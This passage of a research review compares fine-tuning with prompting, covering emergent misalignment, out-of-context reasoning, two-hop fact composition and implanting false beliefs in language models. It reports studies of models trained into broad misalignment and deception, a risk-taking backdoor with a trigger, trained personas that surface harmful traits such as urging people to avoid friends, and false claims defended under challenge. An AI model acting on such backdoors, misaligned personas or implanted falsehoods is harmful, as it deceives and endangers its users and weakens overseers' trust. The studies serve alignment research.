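In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of the changed default in the model's earlier training. They compared which questions drew harmful answers from the misaligned model and from the raw text predictor that existed before safety training. The correlation on two large sets of questions was only about 0.3, so the raw model's tendencies account for at most about a tenth of the variation. This is weaker than we would expect if fine-tuning merely undid the safety training. Misalignment usually increased as the model fit the narrow data more closely, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not give much less misalignment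 for the same fit. Harmful intent in the data is not the only cause, since even the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

### Narrow training that leaves the default mostly alone

If narrow data always changed broad defaults, one could treat this as something that weight updates do and prompts don't. But the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior. With r for the rate before training and r' for the rate after, they calculated

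Δ = (r' − r)/(1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, although that model also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. It was 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. In Gemma-4-31B most of the change was in deception. The Qwen result may come from the training method, since LoRA adjusted the attention matrices in only 16 of that model's 64 layers and left the mechanism that mixes tokens in the other 48 untouched.

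According to *Objective Matters* (2026), training objectives that penalize departures from the original model, or that contrast safe answers with unsafe ones, effectively prevented changes of persona. These objectives can reduce how well the model learns the intended task.

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a default in a different direction from the one the training data suggest. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from coastal US states as its favorites and another to name teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed from the original model's, but were mostly similar to each other and had no clear partisan leaning. Both models occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at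 1 out of 9, where the original model answered 9. When asked to explain the rating, the southern model sometimes replied that it should have been a 9. The training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or just made them less coherent. In either case, the weight update changed the default without producing a stable new attitude.

### Trained defaults also depend on context

One might object that a trained default is no less conditional than a prompted one, because prompts can override it. For example, an instruction to refuse removed most of the harmful compliance that Zhao and colleagues had trained into a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines an internal direction associated with the default assistant persona and describes models' position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and certain kinds of natural conversation can push a model away from that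 position.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such shifts in long coding sessions. Asked for its favorite programming language in a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might name Python and give a reason. The researchers interrupted copies of a real session at twelve points to ask unrelated questions, then did the same after meaningless filler text of equal length. On a scale from 0 to 3, the real session weakened the usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. The shift often appeared early instead of building up, and other sessions had a similar effect, so it seems to come from realistic content in general and not from length alone.

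Even tiny changes to a prompt can affect how misaligned a model's answers are. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight questions used to detect emergent misalignment. In the models they tested, the average evilness score varied by about 50 to 75 points out of 100 between versions of the same question.

A default, by definition, holds only when nothing in the conversation tells the model to do otherwise, so an instruction that overrides it is not evidence against it. This answers the case of Zhao and colleagues, but not the coding sessions, in which nobody told the model to have favorites. All text seems to influence the model somewhat, and few real conversations meet the condition in this definition exactly.

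Trained and prompted behaviors still differ in how they return. In a new conversation with no system prompt, the trained behavior comes back and the prompted one doesn't. Within a long session, Ding and colleagues restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style. Their control exchanges suggest that much of this recovery came from the interruption itself rather than the reminder. A trained default may therefore return without anyone restating it, whereas prompted personas have so far needed reminders and drifted toward the trained default without them. Training and prompting thus differ in degree, in the range of contexts that a behavior survives.

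### A comparison that could decide the matter

Most experiments so far compare careful training with a quickly written prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) is broader than most, comparing prompting, steering and fine-tuning across 50 behaviors with 1,000 test queries for each. But its prompts were direct role assignments beginning "You are", so any advantage for fine-tuning could still reflect a weak prompt.

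A better comparison would start from one model and one set of training examples. One team would fine-tune the model on the examples, and the other would spend similar effort finding a prompt, which could include the examples. Both versions would answer the same new queries, and the researchers would compare the answers query by query, because Li and colleagues' results show that an average can hide large differences. Both versions would also go through the same long conversations, some including requests to abandon the behavior. The prompted version would run once with the prompt only at the start and once with the prompt repeated on every turn.

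If the best prompt matched the trained model on the first turn, and repeating the prompt maintained the match on later turns, training would have added only convenience and control in that case. If the match failed later despite the repetition, the prompt would not have reproduced the trained behavior's resistance to other text. If no prompt came close even on the first turn, the behavior would be a good candidate for one that no prompt could produce in the original model, though a more thorough search might still find one that works.

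## Out-of-context reasoning: using trained facts that are not in the prompt

A prompt may be able to produce the same behavior as out-of-context reasoning by stating the fact that the model would otherwise have to learn in training. In the Altmoor example, the trained model avoids the closed bridge although nobody has mentioned the closure. If a user adds "The bridge at Altmoor has closed" to the original model's prompt, that model will probably suggest the same route. This would no longer count as out-of-context reasoning, because the premise is now in the context.

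A model that uses a fact not mentioned in the prompt must have it in its weights, so it is true almost by definition that some of the information behind its answers came from outside the prompt. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that no prompt could have made the original model give the same answers. That claim needs evidence, above all from experiments that put the same information in the prompt.

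### How the definition developed

Berglund and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning in 2023 to predict whether models would come to recognize safety tests. A model might train on a paper about a test and later receive a question from that test in a prompt that doesn't name it. The researchers define a model as reasoning out of context if a training document influences its answer to a prompt and seeing the connection between the document and the prompt takes sophisticated understanding. They concede that nearly all reasoning by language models fits this definition to some degree, since it always relies on information from outside the prompt.

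Evans's 2026 definition instead counts reasoning as out-of-context when it does not appear in the context window. It therefore also covers a model that combines two facts from its prompt without writing out the steps. Evans suggests that the unwritten reasoning happens in the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token, or partly during training, as the model finds a compact way to store many observations.

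### Chatbots that a model had only read about

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, replies in German. Others reply with an antonym, with a country's calling code, or always with the sentence "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training data contained no examples of these chatbots' answers. The researchers then asked the model to answer questions as each chatbot.

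The first attempt failed. After training on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Replacing the copies with paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%, and adding examples of three other chatbots acting on their descriptions raised it to about 37%. They left open why paraphrases help. One possibility is that a model can learn to reproduce a repeated sentence without connecting it to anything else.

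Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In the runs that averaged 37%, GPT-3 always produced the fixed sentence and gave correct antonyms 70% of the time, but never answered in German as Pangolin. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. In this version, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one wording of the test prompt. Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions, so the difficulty was in acting on them.

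The researchers also put the task description in the prompt, after worked examples of other instructions. This consistently worked better than training on the descriptions, and the gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 model than for one with 6.7 billion weights.

Trained descriptions can still matter when nobody thinks to put them in the prompt. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10 more. The English prompt did not mention German. A model first trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and averaged a reward of 9.16. A control model without those descriptions never earned the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. A hint about German in the prompt would presumably have helped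 the control model too, but someone would have had to know about the bonus to write it.

### Rules that no document states

Berglund and colleagues trained their models on a description of the behavior. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) provided no such description. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on scattered observations and asked about the fact or rule behind them, without letting the model write out any reasoning.

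| Task | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a coded city, such as "City 50337", and known cities | The model named the right city 56% of the time |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names | It gave correct definitions a probability of 43%, against a baseline of 3% |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | In 22 of 24 models, the probabilities revealed whether a coin's chance of heads was 70% or 80% |
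| Mixture of functions | Examples from one of two unnamed functions at a time | It identified the pair poorly, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | It gave the right hidden values a probability of 80% on average |

The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the coded ones, so the model could not just pick a near neighbor. It could also use its conclusion to answer a question about which food people commonly eat in the coded city. It gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighboring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

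Treutlein and colleagues then placed up to 200 of the training documents in the original GPT-3.5's prompt. On all five tasks, this worked less well than fine-tuning, and it essentially failed for locations, coins and parity. This seems at first to support the claim that training can do something prompting can't.

However, fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. Performance hardly improved between 10 and 200 examples in the prompt, so Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the number of examples was the problem, but this does not show what would happen with thousands. They also chose the tasks to demonstrate learning by fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompts. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 learned better than GPT-3.5 from examples in the prompt. In the coin task, GPT-3.5 seems to have had enough information but failed to use it. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence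 takes at least 122 flips, and a prompt can hold 200.

The comparison also excluded written reasoning. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, so a model that could calculate in writing could in principle identify the city from a few lines of data. Someone who already knows the answer could also put "City 50337 is Paris" in the prompt, and the original model would then find questions about the city's country or food easy. This prompt counts as reaching the behavior in the bare sense, but the person writing it has already done the inference that the fine-tuned model had to do itself.

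### Models that describe their own training

Some fine-tuned models can also state a tendency that their training data demonstrated but never described. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on examples of insecure code can state "The code I write is insecure". In a similar experiment, researchers trained models to choose the riskier of two options without labeling it as such, and the models later described themselves as risk-takers.

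Researchers call this behavioral self-awareness, which here means only that a model describes its own behavior accurately. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single rank-one LoRA update can reliably produce it. A single steering vector recovered nearly all of that update's effect on behavior. The self-awareness was specific to each task, so the models had not acquired a general ability to inspect themselves.

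A prompt that begins "You always take risks" would produce the same self-description, but the model would only be repeating the prompt. The trained model can describe itself this way even if the word "risk" never appears in its training data. Its report might be accurate because training strengthened a general concept of risk, which affects both the model's choices and its words.

### One added vector as an explanation

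In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation in Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the risk task and on two of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, locations and functions. Updating one well-chosen layer often worked at least as well as updating all of them.

They then recorded the vector that the update added to that layer's output at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The rank-64 update could have added vectors in 64 independent directions, but nearly all the recorded vectors lay along almost the same line, so the update had in effect become a steering vector.

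Adding this vector without the rest of the update reproduced some of the out-of-context reasoning, although less reliably. Wang and colleagues also trained single vectors from scratch, and these did at least as well as LoRA on the three tasks. They added the vector to the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only to the tokens of the code name in the other two.

They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant concept and has internal mechanisms that use it for many purposes. If training makes "City 50337" act like "Paris" inside the model, the model can use what it already knows about French food and geography to answer questions about the city. The words most closely related to the vector for cautious behavior included "cautious", "lowering", and words for reduction in several languages.

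The vectors for cities and functions were harder to interpret. They had little in common with the activation differences one would expect them to resemble, such as the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for London's code name. Repeated training runs also produced different vectors. Quite different vectors can therefore have similar effects, and the model may not have a single "London" direction for training to find.

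If the hypothesis is right, it counts against the claim that no prompt could give the same answers. The mechanisms that answer questions about Paris exist before the fine-tuning, and the word "Paris" in a prompt can activate them. Steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt produces, but a prompt can still lead to the same answers.

The account has been less successful with backdoors. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger was present. Adding a vector every time, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce this conditional behavior. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger when there is one. But neither this vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

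### Why training links facts that occur together

A steering vector can explain how a concept spreads to new questions, but not why training connects one fact with another. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces this connection to how transformers store their attention weights.

Researchers fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data gave every person's city but the language of only a fifth of them. If the people in Paris whose language was given spoke French, the models inferred that the others in Paris did too. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by probability, with rank 0 for the most probable, and the correct language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13.

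From the same training, models also learned connections that make no sense, such as one between where people live and which programming language they use. Huang and colleagues call the resulting false inferences hallucinations. For four kinds of arbitrary or false pairing, the average rank of the answer that fit the pattern ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, where 0 is the top rank. A random order would give 4.5, and guessing among the five answers of the right type would give 2. Some models clearly learned some of the false connections, but others were close to guessing.

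The theory concerns two matrices in the attention step. The value matrix produces the vectors that attention blends, and the output matrix transforms the result. Since the model applies one after the other, mathematicians often replace them with a single matrix, their product. Both versions can represent the same functions, but Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads them to different solutions.

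Suppose the data give a city and a language for Alice but only a city for Raul. The entries below are the model's preferences for Paris over other cities and for French over other languages.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

Training requires the three known entries to be about 1 and leaves x free. Gradient descent on the combined matrix favors the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the model does not favor any answer about Raul's language.

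When gradient descent trains the two matrices separately, it favors the product with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. For a two-by-two matrix like this one, the nuclear norm is

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

At x = 0, this is √5, or about 2.24. The minimum is 2, at x = 1, where the model is as confident about Raul's French as about Alice's. The two columns are then identical, and the matrix has rank one:

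(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1)

The model has stored a single pattern, "Paris and French", and applied it to both people.

The preference weakens when the data contain fewer complete examples. If Alice's language is stated but the languages of four other people in Paris are not, the same calculation with the known entries held at 1 gives x = 0.5. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' theorem that the preference is at least the square root of the ratio of complete to incomplete examples, up to a maximum of 1. The preference stays above zero as long as there is at least one complete example, which helps explain why a few examples are enough.

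The calculation is the same if we replace "French" with "Java". Gradient descent on separate matrices therefore favors sensible and senseless connections alike, although earlier training can make the sensible ones easier to learn. In an experiment with small one-layer transformers, both versions fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices got the missing answers right. The proof assumes a single layer with a simplified, fixed attention pattern, so it is at best a partial explanation for large models.

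A prompt could state the same rules, including the false one about Java, and a model that follows instructions could apply them to Raul. The theory explains why training can establish a rule that nobody wrote down, but it does not show that a prompt couldn't establish the same rule.

### Two-hop questions

Raul's case is easy because people in the same city share a language. Most facts don't follow a pattern like that. Suppose Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to find Hay first and then her birthplace. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

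Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 sets of such facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine facts. On the other 243, the models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

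One reason could be the order in which the model stores the facts. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so if Hay's birthplace is stored below the layer that identifies Hay as the spouse, the model finds her name too late to look up the town. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed to combine them.

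The models succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. This helps explain why Treutlein and colleagues' models could name the food of a city referred to only by a code. They had learned only the city's identity from fine-tuning and already knew about its food.

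Models often fail even this easier kind of question. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, then asked, for example, who leads that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time. Shi argues that ordinary fine-tuning stores a new country, such as "Japan", as a word to say, but the second step needs the model to represent the country internally at the end of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of".

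To test this, Shi replaced the internal vector at that position with the original model's vector for the new country. With no other change, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions in Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Shi then added a term to the training objective that brings the two vectors together:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector at the end of the phrase in the model being trained, and e is the original model's vector for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Another term preserves the facts about other people. The table shows percent accuracy on 213 two-hop questions.

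| Model | With its original facts | After ordinary fine-tuning | With Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 63 |

Much of the two-hop failure therefore comes from how fine-tuning writes a fact, not from an inability to combine facts.

Models have also become better at combining facts they learned in their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested whether models could answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, but every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not turn off Gemini's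 written reasoning directly and instead discarded answers that showed any, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60% and three-hop accuracy from 18% to 34%. The numbers contain no relevant information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. A prompt can therefore help a model combine facts stored in its weights without supplying any of those facts.

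Putting the facts in the prompt usually helps much more. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off. The models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. They answered only 37% to 64% correctly from memory, although they knew each fact separately. On six-hop questions, accuracy was 4% to 29% from the prompt and 2% to 6% from memory. Six-hop accuracy was highest, at 36% to 71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory.

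Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues listed a random network's connections in the prompt, models could name a direct neighbor of a given point almost every time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Many paths lead away from each point in such a network, whereas the chains of facts each have a clear next step.

Ordinary training seems to develop this skill slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a birth-year question that required going through another person born in the same year. Most models scored close to chance, and only those with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

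The training objective may partly explain why models fail to combine facts they have learned. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then designed a transformer that runs its layers twice and passes the linking entity to the second run as if it were an input token. Two of the three versions answered nearly every question when trained to predict only the answers. When they trained such models to predict every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose at first and then declined, although the models still recalled both facts.

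### A prompt that brings out an unmentioned trait

In the experiments so far, the information came from either the prompt or training, except when questions let the model draw on both. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied a case where the behavior depends on both a prompt and a trained fact. They invented three characters with two traits each. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction.

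After this training alone, the models did not show either trait to a notable extent. The researchers then wrote system prompts that asked for one trait without mentioning the other. For Ducky, a prompt might ask for friendly explanations in the manner of a rubber duck. They tested three wordings per character, with 100 answers each, and counted how often the unmentioned trait appeared.

| Trait in the prompt | Unmentioned trait | Range over three wordings | Average | Same prompts without the document training |
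|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | Prefers acacia trees | 45–73% | 56% | 0% |
| Fascinated by quantum physics | Wants to conquer humanity | 21–62% | 47% | 0% |
| Explains like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 37–59% | 45% | 0% |

Hahm and colleagues call such a link a behavioral coupling. The link did not come from the prompt, because the same words had no such effect on models without the document training (last column). The trained model had to connect the trait in the prompt with a character the prompt did not name, and then also show that character's other trait.

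Fine-tuning on one trait also brought out the other, at rates of 23% to 93% across two models. The effect was fairly selective. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model to love cats or eagles, the preference for acacia trees appeared in 0% and 9% of answers. The documents may have encouraged this, because the instructions for writing them stated that those who prefer other animals also prefer other trees.

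The links could also form chains. One set of documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After training on both sets and then on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers to the relevant questions, although no document had paired whisky with rubber ducks. Some links worked in only one direction. For example, fine-tuning the model to discourage friendships did not make it adopt the rubber-duck style.

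These results mean that the same system prompt can be harmless with one model and harmful with another, and a deployer cannot tell which by reading the prompt. Even without the training, the original model might well show the harmful trait if its system prompt told it to discourage friendships, or included one of the documents about Ducky and asked it to play the character. The zeros in the table show only that prompts without the link did not produce the unmentioned trait.

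### What a prompt would have to supply

The evidence supports the claim that the information came from outside the prompt, especially the controls without document training, where the prompts were identical and only the weights differed. It does not show that training was necessary to get these answers, because models usually did better when researchers put the chatbot descriptions or the linked facts in the prompt than when the models had learned the same information in training. Treutlein and colleagues' tasks are the main exception, but their prompts contained raw observations, and a short statement of the conclusion in the prompt would probably have been enough.

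But such a statement supplies part of the ability, as the French-English dictionary does. To test whether the original model can work out the city itself, the prompt would have to contain only the observations, as many as fit in the context window, and leave room for written reasoning.

When training has led the model to a simple conclusion, a single prompt stating that conclusion can easily serve all the queries. The 25,225 training examples in the locations task can be summarized as the names of five cities, which fit in five short lines. Millions of unrelated facts, such as account codes, can't be summarized this way, so they might not fit in a prompt, whether or not answering requires reasoning.

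## Whether facts in the prompt and facts in the weights are used alike

Even when a fact fits easily into a prompt, a model may use it differently from a fact it learned in training. A fair comparison has to supply the same information both ways. In the most careful comparisons so far, models drew conclusions more easily from facts in the prompt but held on to trained claims more firmly when challenged.

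### Facts that work in only one direction

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't answer the question "Who is A's son?" Researchers call this the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues studied it in Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They compared fine-tuning the model on a dataset with putting the dataset in the prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained a random eighth of the documents.

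One dataset described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The test gave only the description, and the researchers checked which of four names the model assigned the highest probability. The model was right nearly every time when the dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same sentences.

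The fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The dataset also included celebrities whose names sometimes came after the description, and the model always favored names it had been trained to produce in that position. The near-zero score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as a failure to make the inference.

Direction may matter because training adjusts the weights to make each token more likely after the tokens before it. Training on a sentence that gives Daphne Barrington's name and then her film makes the film's title more likely after her name, but doesn't directly make her name more likely after the title. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can find the title and retrieve the name beside it, so the order matters much less.

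Lampinen and colleagues also built datasets from nonsense words, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. In one, the model read that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another contained syllogisms with premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." For the largest, they took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes".

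| Material | What the test required | Advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | Name the person described | Very large |
| Nonsense comparisons | Reverse a comparison | Noticeable but smaller |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Draw the conclusion | Large |
| Renamed categories | Recognize a rephrased fact | Some |
| Renamed categories | Reverse a fact or combine two | Larger |
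| Renamed categories | Infer facts about a category from its parent category alone | Minimal |

Fine-tuning did better than chance on the reversals in the last dataset, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which raises the probability it assigns to "eagles are a type of bird". The reversal curse is therefore strongest for isolated facts.

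Several things limit the prompt's advantage. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B sometimes did worse with the prompt than after fine-tuning, such as on syllogisms. In a preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure, the prompt worked better when there were few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as more were added. This may help explain why Treutlein and colleagues found an advantage for training, since their models had to infer a rule from thousands of scattered observations, while Lampinen and colleagues' questions mostly needed one or two stated facts.

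### Training on conclusions drawn in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues found that they could fix much of the weakness by letting the model reason about the data before training. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset with one document and asked it to list everything that followed from that document. Then they fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences.

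Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose almost to the level reached with the dataset in the prompt. On several other tests, the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one. Training on each sentence separately increased the benefit. The researchers suggest that the model learns less from a fact when the preceding sentences already make it easy to predict.

This repair resembles context distillation, because the model first works something out with the material in its prompt and then learns to do without that material. The higher scores show that a model can be trained on information and still be unable to use it for some of the questions that information could answer. They don't show that training can do more than a prompt, since someone could also put the inferences in the prompt.

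### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model may also have learned a fact but fail to give it when asked in a particular way. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the two kinds of learning. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy's training data contained only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other's gave the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

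The table shows how often each copy could name the new capitals, in percent.

| Request | Trained first on statements | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |

Both copies had learned the capitals, but the first could rarely produce them unless the request resembled the training sentences. Its score on the list form, "- Capital of X:", stayed at zero even when it was trained on the new facts for four times as long. Earlier practice with currencies helped almost as much as practice with capitals, and even practice with wrong capitals helped considerably. So some of what the second copy had learned about answering requests did not depend on the particular facts.

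Jang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the model's internal vector just before the answer. When they replaced this vector in a failing list request with the one from the matching statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A vector taken from a statement about a different country worked nearly as well, so the vector did not need to contain the answer. The researchers also shifted the vector while the model was learning the facts, and the model then answered 94.3% of requests of the form "The capital of X:" without further intervention.

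Rewriting the list request to end in "is" produced the same improvement without access to the model's internals, raising accuracy to 94.8%. A model can therefore recall a trained fact in response to one prompt but not another very similar one, and a tester who tried only the list form would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing. The effect is probably weaker in large models trained on many kinds of request, since even the small Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list requests without help.

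Other work suggests that models can learn to access stored facts with little training. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), researchers trained a model to give facts about invented subjects when the grammar of the text showed which kind of fact came next. They then fine-tuned it on only some of the subjects to infer the kind of fact from examples in the prompt. The ability carried over to the other subjects, and the paper describes the change as a new way of accessing facts, with no new facts learned. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang and Lee (2026) proved that the number of training examples needed by a one-layer transformer with a built-in store of facts grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of facts. Some fine-tuning that seems to add knowledge may therefore mostly make existing knowledge easier to access.

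### False claims under pressure

The evidence in favor of training comes mainly from experiments with false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats an implanted claim as it treats ordinary knowledge. They call this belief depth and measure it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it with internal vectors that resemble those for true statements.

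They chose 24 false claims and wrote a detailed account of a world in which each one was true. One claim was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between full accounts of the true and false versions.
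- **Model editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights directly to link a subject with a new fact, such as cake baking with 450°F. The researchers broke each account into single-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The model trained on 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The generated documents averaged about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens per claim.

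Both the prompts and the documents changed how the model handled related tasks. With either, it would use the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, or account for the extra heat when estimating how much bakeries spend on maintenance. Model editing mostly failed to do this, and often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the claims in three ways. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that supported the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on the documents usually kept it.

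For example, one false claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when they had rejected it. Told that it had been trained on something false, the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said that it had failed. In the debate, the trained model defended its version with invented details about rural turnout. The prompted model conceded that its story was "problematic" but never fully gave it up.

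Slocum and colleagues trained six claims into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Its agreement with the claims hardly changed over reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens, and it switched between agreeing and disagreeing partway through in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning training may not have taught models to question claims they already treat as true.

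Agreement usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of the account worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply it elsewhere. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that training on a fact doesn't automatically make its consequences available.

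### Claims that training could not make convincing

Training worked less well when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. For the same length of training, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered agreement with another egregiously false claim from 80% to 50%.

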